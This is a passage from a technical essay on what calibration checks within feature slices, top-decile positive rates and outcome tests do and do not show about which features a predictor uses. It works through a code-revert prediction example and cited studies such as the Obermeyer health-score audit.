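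*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result with real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The study built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores were about equally accurate on British test data from the UK Biobank. Their accuracy varied far more on people classed as non-British, and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British data (rank correlation 0.135). A standard heuristic for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data, but no better on the rest. The scores predict a measurement, not a yes-or-no outcome, and the study compared errors, not calibration. Still, the training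 data gave little reason to prefer one variant over another, and the choice affected how accurate the scores were on a different population.

Such models are also not hard to produce. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models to fit the same data while relying on different features.

New data will sometimes separate the features for the engineer, but it can also contain the same coincidences. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. These models can often succeed with a shortcut, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question. The paper split the test questions by whether a shortcut could solve them, and measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy between the two parts. It then applied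 this measure to models trained on other datasets used to test whether models generalise. For two of these, TriviaQA and SearchQA, the average drop was about five times as large as for a model trained on the original dataset, SQuAD. A model that uses the shortcuts could therefore do well on the new data too.

This measure is a slice comparison, so it has the weakness described above. Accuracy might drop because the questions that the shortcut can't solve are harder in other ways. The measurement alone doesn't justify the word "reliance", though knowing in advance which shortcuts such models tend to use makes that interpretation more plausible.

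Which feature a model relies on can also matter when the features always vary together. In Hardt and colleagues' two populations, one score uses a person's group membership and the other uses income. Many people would consider only the first discriminatory, although the numbers are identical.

### Features that are not columns

So far, size and core code have been columns in a table, which makes it clear what it means to change one and leave the rest alone. A language model that receives the text of a code change has no such columns. It could infer the size from the number of edited lines, the number of files or a description such as "minor fix". It could infer whether the change touches core code from file paths, function names or reviewers' names.

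Slicing is still possible, since it only requires someone to label each case. But the cues for a concept tend to occur together, so the model could be using any of several, and it is no longer obvious how to test which. Images have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied strongly on the ink marks around lesions that doctors considered cancerous. Those marks would be absent if the classifier examined the skin before a doctor did. An image dataset doesn't record which images contain ink unless someone thinks to add that label.

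Deleting a concept from a text may not remove the information. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) notes that if someone deletes a person's race from a question, a language model may still infer it from the person's name, so an unchanged answer would not show that the model ignores race. Replacing the stated race with a different one is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model may use the stated value instead of inferring one. The engineer could likewise replace a core file path with a non-core one, but the function names might still reveal the original path.

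Rewriting the whole text to remove every cue risks changing something else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of this kind intractable and approximates them with rewrites by language models. Editing a model's internal representation carries the same risk. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that when researchers altered a language model's representation of gender, the professions in the biographies it was completing could change too.

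Finally, a language model's output may change after any edit, even one that preserves the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing edits that change the concept of interest with superficial edits that shouldn't affect the output. Suppose the engineer swaps core file paths for non-core ones in 100 code changes and the predictions move by four points on average. If rewording the descriptions of the same changes also moves the predictions by about four points, the result is not good evidence that the model relies on whether a change touches core code.

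## What calibration within a slice shows

Slicing shows whether the predictions already contain the information that a feature offers, but not which inputs the model reads. Knowing the slice would improve the predictions if the predictor is miscalibrated in some slice, but not if it is calibrated in every slice. Both results hold for any predictor and take a few lines of algebra to prove.

### What follows from a pass

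Suppose a predictor f is calibrated in every slice of a feature Z, meaning that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, Z = z) = p for every prediction p and every value z.

1. Average both sides over all the predictions in slice z. The left side becomes the slice's base rate, P(Y = 1 | Z = z), and the right side becomes its average prediction, E[f(X) | Z = z].
2. The average prediction in each slice therefore equals the base rate there.
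3. If two slices have different base rates, their average predictions differ by the same amount.
4. The predictions therefore vary with Z, so they carry information about it.

Someone who saw only Model A's predictions could guess whether each change is large and be right 80% of the time. For example, 3,200 of the 4,000 changes with a prediction of 25% are large. The predictions carry this information because Model A reads core code, which is a proxy for size.

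A pass also means that the feature by itself adds no information about the outcome beyond the prediction. Large and small changes with a prediction of 25% have the same revert rate, so an engineer who knows the prediction learns nothing more about the risk from the size. Pfohl and colleagues call this property sufficiency, as the fairness literature does. It is slightly weaker than calibration within slices, because it requires the slices' calibration curves to coincide but not to lie on the diagonal.

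If the base rate is the same in every slice, passing the check is almost no evidence of whether the predictor uses the slicing variable. Suppose 20% of changes are reverted on every day of the week. A constant forecast of 20% then passes the check by day, although it ignores everything about the change. A predictor that uses the day can pass too. Suppose new authors write a fifth of the changes each day, and 43% of their changes are reverted on Fridays and 33% on other days. For experienced authors, the rates are 14.25% on Fridays and 16.75% on other days. A predictor that outputs these four rates makes good use of the day, but it passes just as the constant does because its forecasts and the revert rate both average 20% on every day.

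Comparing only averages would be even less informative here. A predictor that uses only the author and gives new authors 35% also averages 20% every day, even though its prediction for them is eight points too low on Fridays.

The check is therefore most useful for features whose base rates differ by much more than the sampling error.

### What follows from a failure

Take a slice that contains a share w of all cases, where the outcomes exceed the predictions by d on average. If someone adds a constant c to every prediction in the slice, the mean squared error there becomes

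E[(Y − f − c)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2cd + c².

The sum of the last two terms is lowest at c = d, where it equals −d². The best constant correction therefore reduces the error in the slice by d² and the Brier score over all cases by wd².

Model B's predictions are on average 6.4 points too low for core changes and 6.4 points too high for the rest, and each slice holds half the cases. Correcting both would cut its Brier score by 0.5 × 0.064² + 0.5 × 0.064², or about 0.0041, from 0.1506 to 0.1465. Model A scores 0.1438, so a correction based only on whether a change touches core code closes about 60% of the gap between the models. Shifting every prediction in a slice by the same amount can't close the rest. For example, it raises the prediction for small core changes by new authors from 26% to only 32.4%, although half of them end in a revert.

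The gain depends on the square of the gap, so small gaps hardly matter. A one-point gap in half the cases yields a gain of only 0.00005, although the gap would be statistically significant with enough data. An analyst should therefore report the size of the gap as well as whether it is significant.

A failure shows that the model either doesn't use or misuses information in the feature, but it doesn't show which. Model B doesn't use the information because its inputs don't include core code. Another predictor might use core code but give it too much weight, averaging 36.4% for core changes and 3.6% for the rest. Its gaps would be as large as Model B's, and correcting them would gain as much. The direction of the gaps helps to tell these cases apart. Averages that are too close together, like Model B's, suggest that the model underuses the information, while averages that are too far apart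 suggest that it overweights core code or a proxy for it.

The training data may also be at fault. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a case's chance of entering the training data depends on both its outcome and its group, even the best model for that data may be miscalibrated by group in the full population. If the company had lost half its records of core changes that were never reverted, a predictor would learn a revert rate of 46% for core changes instead of 30%, however well it used the feature.

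### Finding failures by predicting the loss

The same algebra works for corrections that vary from case to case. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, consider any correction δ(x) between −1 and 1 that is correlated with the predictor's errors, so that E[δ(X)(Y − f(X))] ≥ β for some β > 0. Adding βδ(x) to the predictions and clipping the results to [0, 1] reduces the mean squared error by at least β². For Model B, δ could be +1 for core changes and −1 for others, which makes β equal to 0.064 and gives the same gain as before. Conversely, if a new predictor has a lower squared error than the old one, the difference between their predictions must be correlated with the old one's errors.

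Gollakota and colleagues use these facts to search for failures without a list of slices. They train a second model to predict the first model's loss, such as its squared error, on each case. The baseline is the loss implied by the first model's probability p, which is p(1 − p) for squared error. When Model B gives a change 26%, the implied loss is 0.19. For small core changes by new authors, half of which are reverted, the actual average loss is 0.31. A second model whose inputs identify changes to core code could learn this and predict the loss more accurately than the baseline.

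They prove that the second model can beat the baseline only if the predictor is miscalibrated somewhere. If the second model's mean squared error in predicting the loss is lower than the baseline's by α, then weighting the cases by a function of the difference between the two loss estimates reveals a calibration error of at least α/2. Squared error misses miscalibration only at predictions of exactly 50%, where the loss is 0.25 whatever happens. They suggest using several loss functions that miss miscalibration at different predictions.

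The experiments covered six types of model on two datasets, one about credit card defaults and the other about bank marketing. The second model generally had a larger advantage when the first model was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. For logistic regression, random forests and simple neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

The second model can also use information that the first never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an outside model for X-rays but also has doctors' notes and patients' histories. The engineer could give the second model any recorded feature of a code change. If the second model succeeds, that is evidence that some feature, or combination of features, would improve the predictions.

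### Features the model never received

Pfohl and colleagues work out when a model passes the check for a group that is not among its inputs. They consider an optimal model, which outputs the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, E[Y | X]. Writing G for the group, such a model is calibrated within every group in either of two situations:

- **The group adds nothing to the inputs.** Formally, P(Y | X, G) = P(Y | X). This is why Model A passes for size.
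- **The inputs reveal the group.** The model's output is an average of the true rates for each group, weighted by how likely each group is given the inputs: E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, G = g] P(G = g | X). If the inputs make one group almost certain, the output is almost exactly the rate for that group.

Model B meets neither condition for core code, but its gap shrinks as size becomes a better proxy for core code. If a share q of large changes and 1 − q of small ones touch core code, and Model B outputs the true rates for each size and type of author, its gap is 40q(1 − q) percentage points. The gap is 6.4 points when q is 80%, as in the example, 3.6 at 90% and 0.4 at 99%. With 5,000 changes in each slice, a gap of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error. Model B would then pass the check for core code without reading that feature, just as Model A passes the check for size.

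When the group adds information and the inputs don't reveal the group, even the best model without the group will usually be miscalibrated within groups. One of the paper's settings resembles a disease that has the same symptoms in two populations but is rarer in one. A model that uses only the symptoms predicts the same risk for everyone with the same symptoms, which is too high for the population where the disease is rarer and too low for the other.

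Pfohl and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two groups and a single input besides the group. For each setting, they trained gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) on 50,000 cases and tested the models on another 20,000. Models that received the group were calibrated within groups in every setting, while models that didn't were miscalibrated wherever the group added information, with one exception. In that setting, a higher input value made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, but the groups' typical values were four standard deviations apart, so the group could be predicted from the input.

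They also used Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. A model that didn't take race or ethnicity as an input showed clear evidence of differing calibration for only one of six groups, the smallest, which had 8,910 of the about 950,000 people. An auditor who sliced its predictions by race would have found large differences in the average prediction and good calibration in most groups, and might have wrongly concluded that the model used race, when its inputs included education, occupation and place of birth.

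The second census task was to predict whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. When the model was not given race or ethnicity, there was evidence that its calibration differed for nearly every group, although the errors were small. Race and ethnicity evidently added more information beyond the other inputs here than in the income task.

A model can also fail the check when it has the feature as an input, so an auditor cannot treat a failure as proof that the feature is missing. Adding race and ethnicity to the income model did not correct the problem in the smallest group, but training a separate model for each group did. The paper suggests that adding the features may have failed because the group was so small.

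Recalibration is similarly limited when a feature is missing. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) examines a method that repeatedly corrects a predictor's remaining errors. When the correction step could not use the feature that defined the groups, it could not fully remove the error within them, because it could adjust predictions based only on the features it had.

### Why ordinary training tends to produce passes

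Most training methods look for predictions with a low average loss. If adding a constant in some slice would lower the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make that change, training should already have made it. Logistic regression is the simplest example. At the coefficients that minimise its usual loss, Σ xⱼ(y − p) = 0 for every input xⱼ. If xⱼ is 1 for large changes and 0 for small ones, the errors for large changes must sum to zero on the training data. This holds even if the best coefficient for size is zero, as it would be if the model also had core code as an input and used it correctly.

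Tax and colleagues describe a similar result for gradient-boosted trees. Training brings E[h(X)(Y − f(X))] close to zero for every small decision tree h. Some of these trees output 1 in a slice and 0 elsewhere, so the average gap between Y and f(X) should be close to zero in any slice that such a tree can define.

An average gap of zero is a weaker condition than calibration within the slice. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) distinguish the two in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. If a learning method can add a correction across a whole slice, it can remove the average gap, a property known as multiaccuracy. If it can also limit the correction to cases with predictions in a certain range, it can achieve multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Earlier theory shows that minimising the loss over a rich enough class of neural networks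 gives multicalibration for groups that smaller networks can define. But as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out, the theory does not specify how much smaller, so an analyst can't use it to predict on which slices a particular model will pass.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how often this happens in practice. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as people over a certain age or Black women. For each type of model, they compared ordinary training with two alternatives. One adds a standard recalibration method, such as isotonic regression, which adjusts predictions without using the groups. The other adds an algorithm designed to calibrate every group. They ran algorithms of this second kind more than 45,000 times with different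 settings.

The results for the smallest tabular dataset, MEPS, are typical. The table gives the calibration error in the worst group, which is roughly the average distance between predicted and observed rates there:

| Model | Ordinary training | With isotonic regression | With the better multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
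| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The first three models were well calibrated overall, and multicalibration algorithms gave no statistically significant improvement in their worst groups. The other three were poorly calibrated overall and improved a lot. On three of the other tabular datasets, the algorithms lowered the worst-group error of well-calibrated models by at most 0.01, but on HMDA they lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.07. Hansen and colleagues attribute the larger drop to ordinary training, which produced worse calibration on HMDA, perhaps because the task is harder.

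For text and images, one of the two algorithms reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The error of an image model on Camelyon17 fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Simple recalibration sometimes reduced the error more. For a language model that flags toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043 for the multicalibration algorithms.

These results support only the claim that well-calibrated models often do about as well in their worst group as special algorithms can make them do. They don't show that the worst group is well calibrated. An error of 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points, is larger than Model B's error on core code. Some of it is probably noise, since MEPS has only about 10,000 cases, but a model could have a real failure as large as Model B's and still look typical in this study.

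Experience at Meta suggests that models often have errors worth correcting. In live tests of 27 models, Tax and colleagues' multicalibration method did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, which adjusts predictions without using any features. On another platform, it improved log loss, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These figures count all the models that improved, including those with very small gains.

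Newer models show a similar pattern. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data. On 81 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the models' 90% intervals usually contained close to 90% of the true values. Every model's intervals contained a smaller share in the worst region of the features than overall, although the shortfall was small for the best three. The benchmark did not test yes-or-no predictions by feature, so these interval results support the point only by analogy.

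Passing a calibration check within a slice is weak evidence that a model uses the feature defining that slice in the way an expert would, because training pushes models towards calibration in many slices at once. These include slices defined by features that the model uses only through a proxy or hardly needs.

### Good calibration overall, poor calibration by feature

A model with excellent overall calibration can still be miscalibrated within subgroups. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2023) trained a neural network to detect heart disease using a dataset of 70,000 patient records and recalibrated it with Platt scaling. They compared the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted answer, with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap was 0.74 percentage points across all patients, but 2.04 points when they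 grouped patients by age. The model was underconfident by more than five points for some younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

The difference was much larger for a network that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. After recalibration, the gap was 1.65 points overall but 9.59 points by age. The network made many more errors for people around 50 than for younger or older people, but its confidence was almost the same at every age. Recalibrating separately in a few age bands reduced the gap by age to 2.11 points without increasing the overall gap.

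Before recalibration, this network's confidence was close to 100%, but only 79.1% of its answers were correct. That fits Hansen and colleagues' finding that models poorly calibrated after ordinary training are the most likely to fail in subgroups. Platt scaling and similar methods can correct the overall gap, but they treat all cases with the same prediction alike, so they can't correct errors that differ by age.

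Kelly and Smyth also prove how far the two measures can diverge. With two possible answers, a model can have no gap overall and a gap of 25 points by feature. For example, its confidence could always be about 75% while it is right every time in one half of the data and half the time in the other. The reverse can also happen. If confidence is 50% in half the cases and 100% in the rest, but 75% of answers are correct at both levels, the overall gap is 25 points. As long as each slice has the same mix of confidence levels, average confidence matches accuracy in every slice, so comparing averages by feature would miss the problem.

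If a model is either overconfident or underconfident everywhere, the two measures are equal. This was the case for the census network before recalibration, when both gaps were 20.67 points. The measures differ only when errors in opposite directions cancel.

### Errors that cancel inside a slice

Errors can also cancel among cases with the same prediction. Model B predicts 21.5% for 4,000 large changes by experienced authors. This is 3.5 points too low for the 3,200 that touch core code and 14 points too high for the other 800. The errors cancel exactly, so Model B looks perfectly calibrated for large changes.

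Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, study the cost of this, known as grouping loss. Their example is a calibrated cancer model that gives a group of people a risk of 60%, when some of them have a risk of 100% and others only 20%. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction. Writing S for the prediction, C for the observed rate among cases with that prediction, and Q for the true probability of each case, the expected Brier score splits into three parts:

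E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first part is calibration error, the second is grouping loss, and the third is irreducible randomness, which no predictor using the same features could remove. In the running example, the true probability depends on the author and core code. Model B has no calibration error, a grouping loss of 0.0068 and an irreducible part of 0.1438. Model A has only the irreducible part.

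Grouping loss can be large even when a forecast is perfectly calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) considers a forecast of 50% for everyone when the true chance is either 90% or 10%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the forecast is calibrated, but grouping loss makes up 0.16 of its 0.25 Brier score.

Analysts usually don't know the true probabilities, so they can't compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by splitting the cases at each level of prediction into regions and measuring how much the observed rates differ between regions, then correcting for sampling noise and binning. For Model B, splitting by core code would find the entire 0.0068, but splitting by size would find none of it, because all the changes with a given prediction are the same size. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the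 wrong split.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that recalibrating within the regions removes the part of the loss that the split reveals. The reduction equals the average variance of the new predictions among cases that had the same old prediction. If the engineer recalibrated Model B separately for core and other changes at each of its four predictions, the result would be identical to Model A. The earlier correction reduces the loss by only 0.0041 because it shifts every prediction in a slice by the same amount.

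Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. They found little or none on standard test images. On a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual depictions of the same kinds of object, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. They also tested a text classifier and found no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used to fine-tune it, but did find it on five new ones. A model can therefore pass a slice check on data like its training data and fail the same check on different data.

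### The same test in economics

Economists have long used a similar test to judge forecasts of inflation and growth. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea of forecast efficiency to Mincer and Zarnowitz in 1969. If forecasters make good use of what they know, their errors should be unrelated to information they had at the time, including the forecasts themselves. The basic test fits a line to outcomes plotted against forecasts. For an efficient forecaster, the line should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one, like the diagonal of a calibration curve.

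A wider version of the test adds other information. In the form used by *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024), it is a regression of the forecast error on the forecast ŷ and other available variables W:

error = α + βŷ + γW + ε

Efficiency requires α, β and γ all to be zero. If W is 1 for large code changes and 0 for small ones, γ measures how much the average error differs between them for a given prediction. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023), which extends the test to quantile forecasts, interprets non-zero coefficients on added variables as a sign that the model should include at least some of them. A failed slice check supports the same conclusion. If γ is zero, as it is for Model A and size, the variable would not improve the forecast in this regression, but the forecaster may not have looked at it.

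Errors can also cancel in economic forecasts. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) warns that a test of whether the average error is zero may miss forecasts that are too high in some economic conditions and too low in others. Fitting Mincer and Zarnowitz's line is a stricter test because it compares forecasts with outcomes across the whole range of forecasts.

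A calibration failure can be misleading when people act on the forecasts, as with hospital risk scores that affect which patients doctors treat. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster whose predictions influence policy, which then changes the outcome. If the forecaster is unsure how policymakers will respond, even the best forecasts are biased, and information the forecaster already had can predict the errors.

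## What the top-decile positive rate shows

Model A gives its highest prediction, 50%, to exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 changes: the core changes by new authors. These make up its top decile, the tenth of changes with the highest scores. Half of them are reverted, so the top-decile positive rate is 50%, two and a half times the base rate.

Like the AUC, the rate measures ranking skill. The engineer can use it to check calibration only by comparing it with the average prediction for those changes. It also depends on the base rate. If only 5% of changes ended in a revert, even a perfect predictor could reach no more than 50%, because reverts would fill only half the decile.

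### Three ways to split the top decile by size

An engineer could compute any of three figures for each size of change, and each measures something different. The table gives all three for Model A, Model B and the predictor that uses only whether the author is new, with ties broken at random.

| | Model A: large | Model A: small | Model B: large | Model B: small | Author only: large | Author only: small |
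|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the slice that reaches the overall top decile | 16% | 4% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive rate of the slice's changes in the overall top decile | 50% | 50% | 44% | no cases | 44% | 26% |
| Positive rate in the slice's own top decile | 50% | 35% | 44% | 26% | 44% | 26% |

The share of each group that reaches the top decile tests whether the ranking matches the engineer's intuition that large changes are riskier. Model A puts 800 of the 5,000 large changes in its top decile and only 200 of the small ones, while the author-only predictor includes equal shares of both. This figure doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the difference is justified. It also can't show that the predictor reads size, since Model A doesn't. Even a top decile drawn entirely from one group isn't conclusive evidence that the predictor reads the feature defining that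 group. Model B's top decile contains only large changes, and Model B does read size. But Model A's top decile contains only core changes, and so does that of its twin, which reads the "protected" label instead of core code.

The positive rate inside the overall top decile can show whether a high score means the same thing for large and small changes. It does for Model A, but not for the author-only predictor, which gives every change in its top decile a score of 35%. That is nine points too low for large changes and nine points too high for small ones.

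The positive rate in a slice's own top decile shows how well the predictor finds the riskiest changes of one size, which would matter to a team that reviews only small changes. Of the 500 small changes that Model A scores highest, 200 have a prediction of 50% and 300 have a prediction of 25%. That gives 100 + 75 = 175 reverts, or 35%, compared with 50% for large changes. The 15-point gap arises because there are fewer high-risk small changes. It doesn't indicate error, since Model A is perfectly calibrated and its average predictions for the two groups are also 35% and 50%.

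This last figure is also poor evidence of whether a predictor reads size. In this example, all the changes in a slice have the same size, so size can't help rank them. Model B and the author-only predictor both rank changes within a slice by author alone and get identical results, although only Model B reads size.

### A limit on what some features can achieve

The overall top-decile positive rate can sometimes rule out an explanation of where a predictor gets its information. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) proves that when selecting a fixed share of cases using a calibrated score, taking the highest scores gives the highest possible positive rate. Model B outputs the true revert rate for every combination of size and author, so no predictor that uses only those two features can do better than its 44%, apart from sampling error. Model A reaches 50%, so it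 must use information other than size and author.

The engineer could find this limit without Model B by tabulating revert rates by size and author and taking the riskiest tenth of changes. But exceeding the limit doesn't identify the extra information, which could come from core code, the label or anything else related to them. It also doesn't show that the predictor uses size or author.

The two models' top deciles differ by only 200 changes. Both include the 800 large core changes by new authors. Model A's other 200 are small core changes, half of which end in a revert, while Model B's are large non-core changes, a fifth of which end in a revert. Model A's top decile therefore has 60 more reverts.

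### Why the highest scores deserve a separate look

People often act only on the highest scores. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score that Meta assigns to every code change. Its example of how Meta tunes the score is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause production incidents.

That 60% is the share of all positives captured in the top decile, which is easy to confuse with the decile's positive rate. The captured share equals the positive rate times the share of cases selected, divided by the base rate. For Model A, this is 50% × 10% / 20%, or 25%. The two figures can differ greatly when the outcome is rare. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident, a top decile containing 60% of those changes would have a positive rate of only 0.6%.

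An earlier version of Meta's score was a logistic regression on features much like the engineer's, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the code belonged to a critical service. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that this regression caught 27.9% of the changes behind severe faults when it blocked the riskiest 10% of changes, and 84.6% when it blocked the riskiest 50%. A language model fine-tuned for the task caught 1.28 times as many as the regression at 10%, but 0.98 times as many at 50%. Anyone comparing the two models therefore needs to use the cut-off that the company will use.

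Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives a rule for when acting on high scores is worthwhile. Suppose the company thinks a change deserves extra review if its risk is at least t. This threshold implies a trade-off, in which an unnecessary review costs t/(1 − t) times as much as catching a revert gains. The net benefit of reviewing every change with a score of at least t is then

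s/(1 − t) × (ȳ − t),

where s is the share of changes selected and ȳ is their observed revert rate. Reviewing them is better than reviewing nothing exactly when ȳ is above t. Hoessly splits ȳ − t into two parts: how far the average prediction for the selected changes exceeds t, and how far the observed rate exceeds that average prediction. The second part is the calibration error where it affects the decision.

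With a threshold of 30%, both models select exactly their top deciles, and both are worth using. But Model B's top decile includes 200 non-core changes with a predicted revert rate of 44%, and only 20% of them are reverted. By the company's own standard, those 200 are not worth reviewing. Model B's predictions for all non-core changes are too high by 6.4 points on average, which is a poor guide to the 24-point error among the ones reviewers would see.

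Errors in the top decile can also have little effect on figures for the whole test set. If Model A predicted 60% instead of 50% for its top decile, its average prediction over all changes would rise only from 20% to 21%, and its Brier score from 0.1438 to 0.1448.

### Inframarginality

A difference between groups in success rates above a cut-off does not by itself show that the groups were treated differently. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing these rates in lending, a method known as the outcome test. His reasoning was that if minority borrowers who receive loans repay them more often than white borrowers do, lenders may be demanding more of minority applicants.

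*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to explain why the outcome test can fail. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test would suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although the threshold is the same for everyone.

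The test is meant to detect a difference in thresholds, which would show up in marginal cases, the people who only just qualify for a search. The success rate instead averages over everyone above the threshold, including those far above it. This problem is called inframarginality. For a predictor f that is calibrated within the slices of a feature Z, the positive rate above a cut-off t is

P(Y = 1 | f(X) ≥ t, Z = z) = E[f(X) | f(X) ≥ t, Z = z].

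The right-hand side is the slice's average score above the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is distributed in that slice.

Model A shows the same effect if the company flags every change with a prediction of at least 20%. This selects 4,200 large changes, of which 29.5% are reverted, and 1,800 small ones, of which 25.6% are reverted. Many of the flagged small changes have a prediction of exactly 20%, while few of the large ones do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a score that is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and reports positive rates of 73.1% and 68.5% at a cut-off of 50%. Benger and Ligett note that such gaps generally occur, even when the scores are the true probabilities.

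Even if we also know the share of each group selected, we can't always tell which group faces the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with success rates of 39% and 44%. In one situation, the thresholds are 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. In the other, they are 30% and 25%, so the same four rates can occur whichever group faces the lower threshold.

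To estimate thresholds from real data, Simoiu and colleagues assumed a particular shape for the distribution of risk in each group and fitted a model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers found contraband 16% of the time, compared with 13% for white drivers. By the outcome test, this would indicate bias against white drivers, but the fitted model gave a lower threshold for black drivers, 6% compared with 9%. This is weaker evidence than the invented examples because the estimated thresholds depend on the assumed shape. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the data alone do not determine such estimates.

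Gaebler and Goel prove that using both rates can work under a weaker assumption, which is that a group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. In that case, if decision-makers select the group less often and its selected members succeed more often, the group faces a higher threshold. They found that the assumption roughly holds in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. It can fail when risk is much more spread out in one group. In their counterexample, lenders apply a 50% threshold to everyone, but they lend to 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time.

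Unlike someone studying police searches, the engineer can see the scores, and can avoid the problem by comparing each slice's positive rate with its own average prediction. For Model A at the 20% cut-off, both figures are 29.5% for large changes and 25.6% for small ones. If a vendor supplied only a list of flagged changes, the engineer couldn't make this comparison either.

### A health score that was calibrated for cost

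The best-known case of a slice check exposing a problem among high scorers comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex needs. At the hospital that supplied the data, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

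The score was not a probability, so the researchers tested calibration by race by asking whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. The answer depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | Score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

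The score was about equally well calibrated for both groups on costs, but not on illness. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Inframarginality can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between patients with the same score, not all patients above the cut-off.

Each group's share of the top scores would have been misleading here. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme, so the score might have seemed to favour them. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

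The developer had trained the algorithm to predict costs. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, which the paper attributes to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats them. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated their illness. The slice check showed that cost was a poor stand-in for need, but only because the researchers also had data on health. As Modenesi and colleagues point out, an audit against costs alone could not have found the problem. The engineer could miss a similar problem if some teams fix their mistakes with further changes instead of reverting them. A predictor of reverts would then rate those teams' work as safe and still look well calibrated when sliced by team.

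Modenesi and colleagues converted the score to a predicted number of chronic conditions and re-audited it on synthetic records that the original team had released. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions and patients had 1.36. But for the 3% of records with the most prior conditions and kidney disease, it predicted 4.3 and patients had 7.7. Part of the racial gap arose because Black patients were more often in groups whose illness the score underestimated regardless of race. About half of their records were in a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, compared with a third of White patients' records. Even within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

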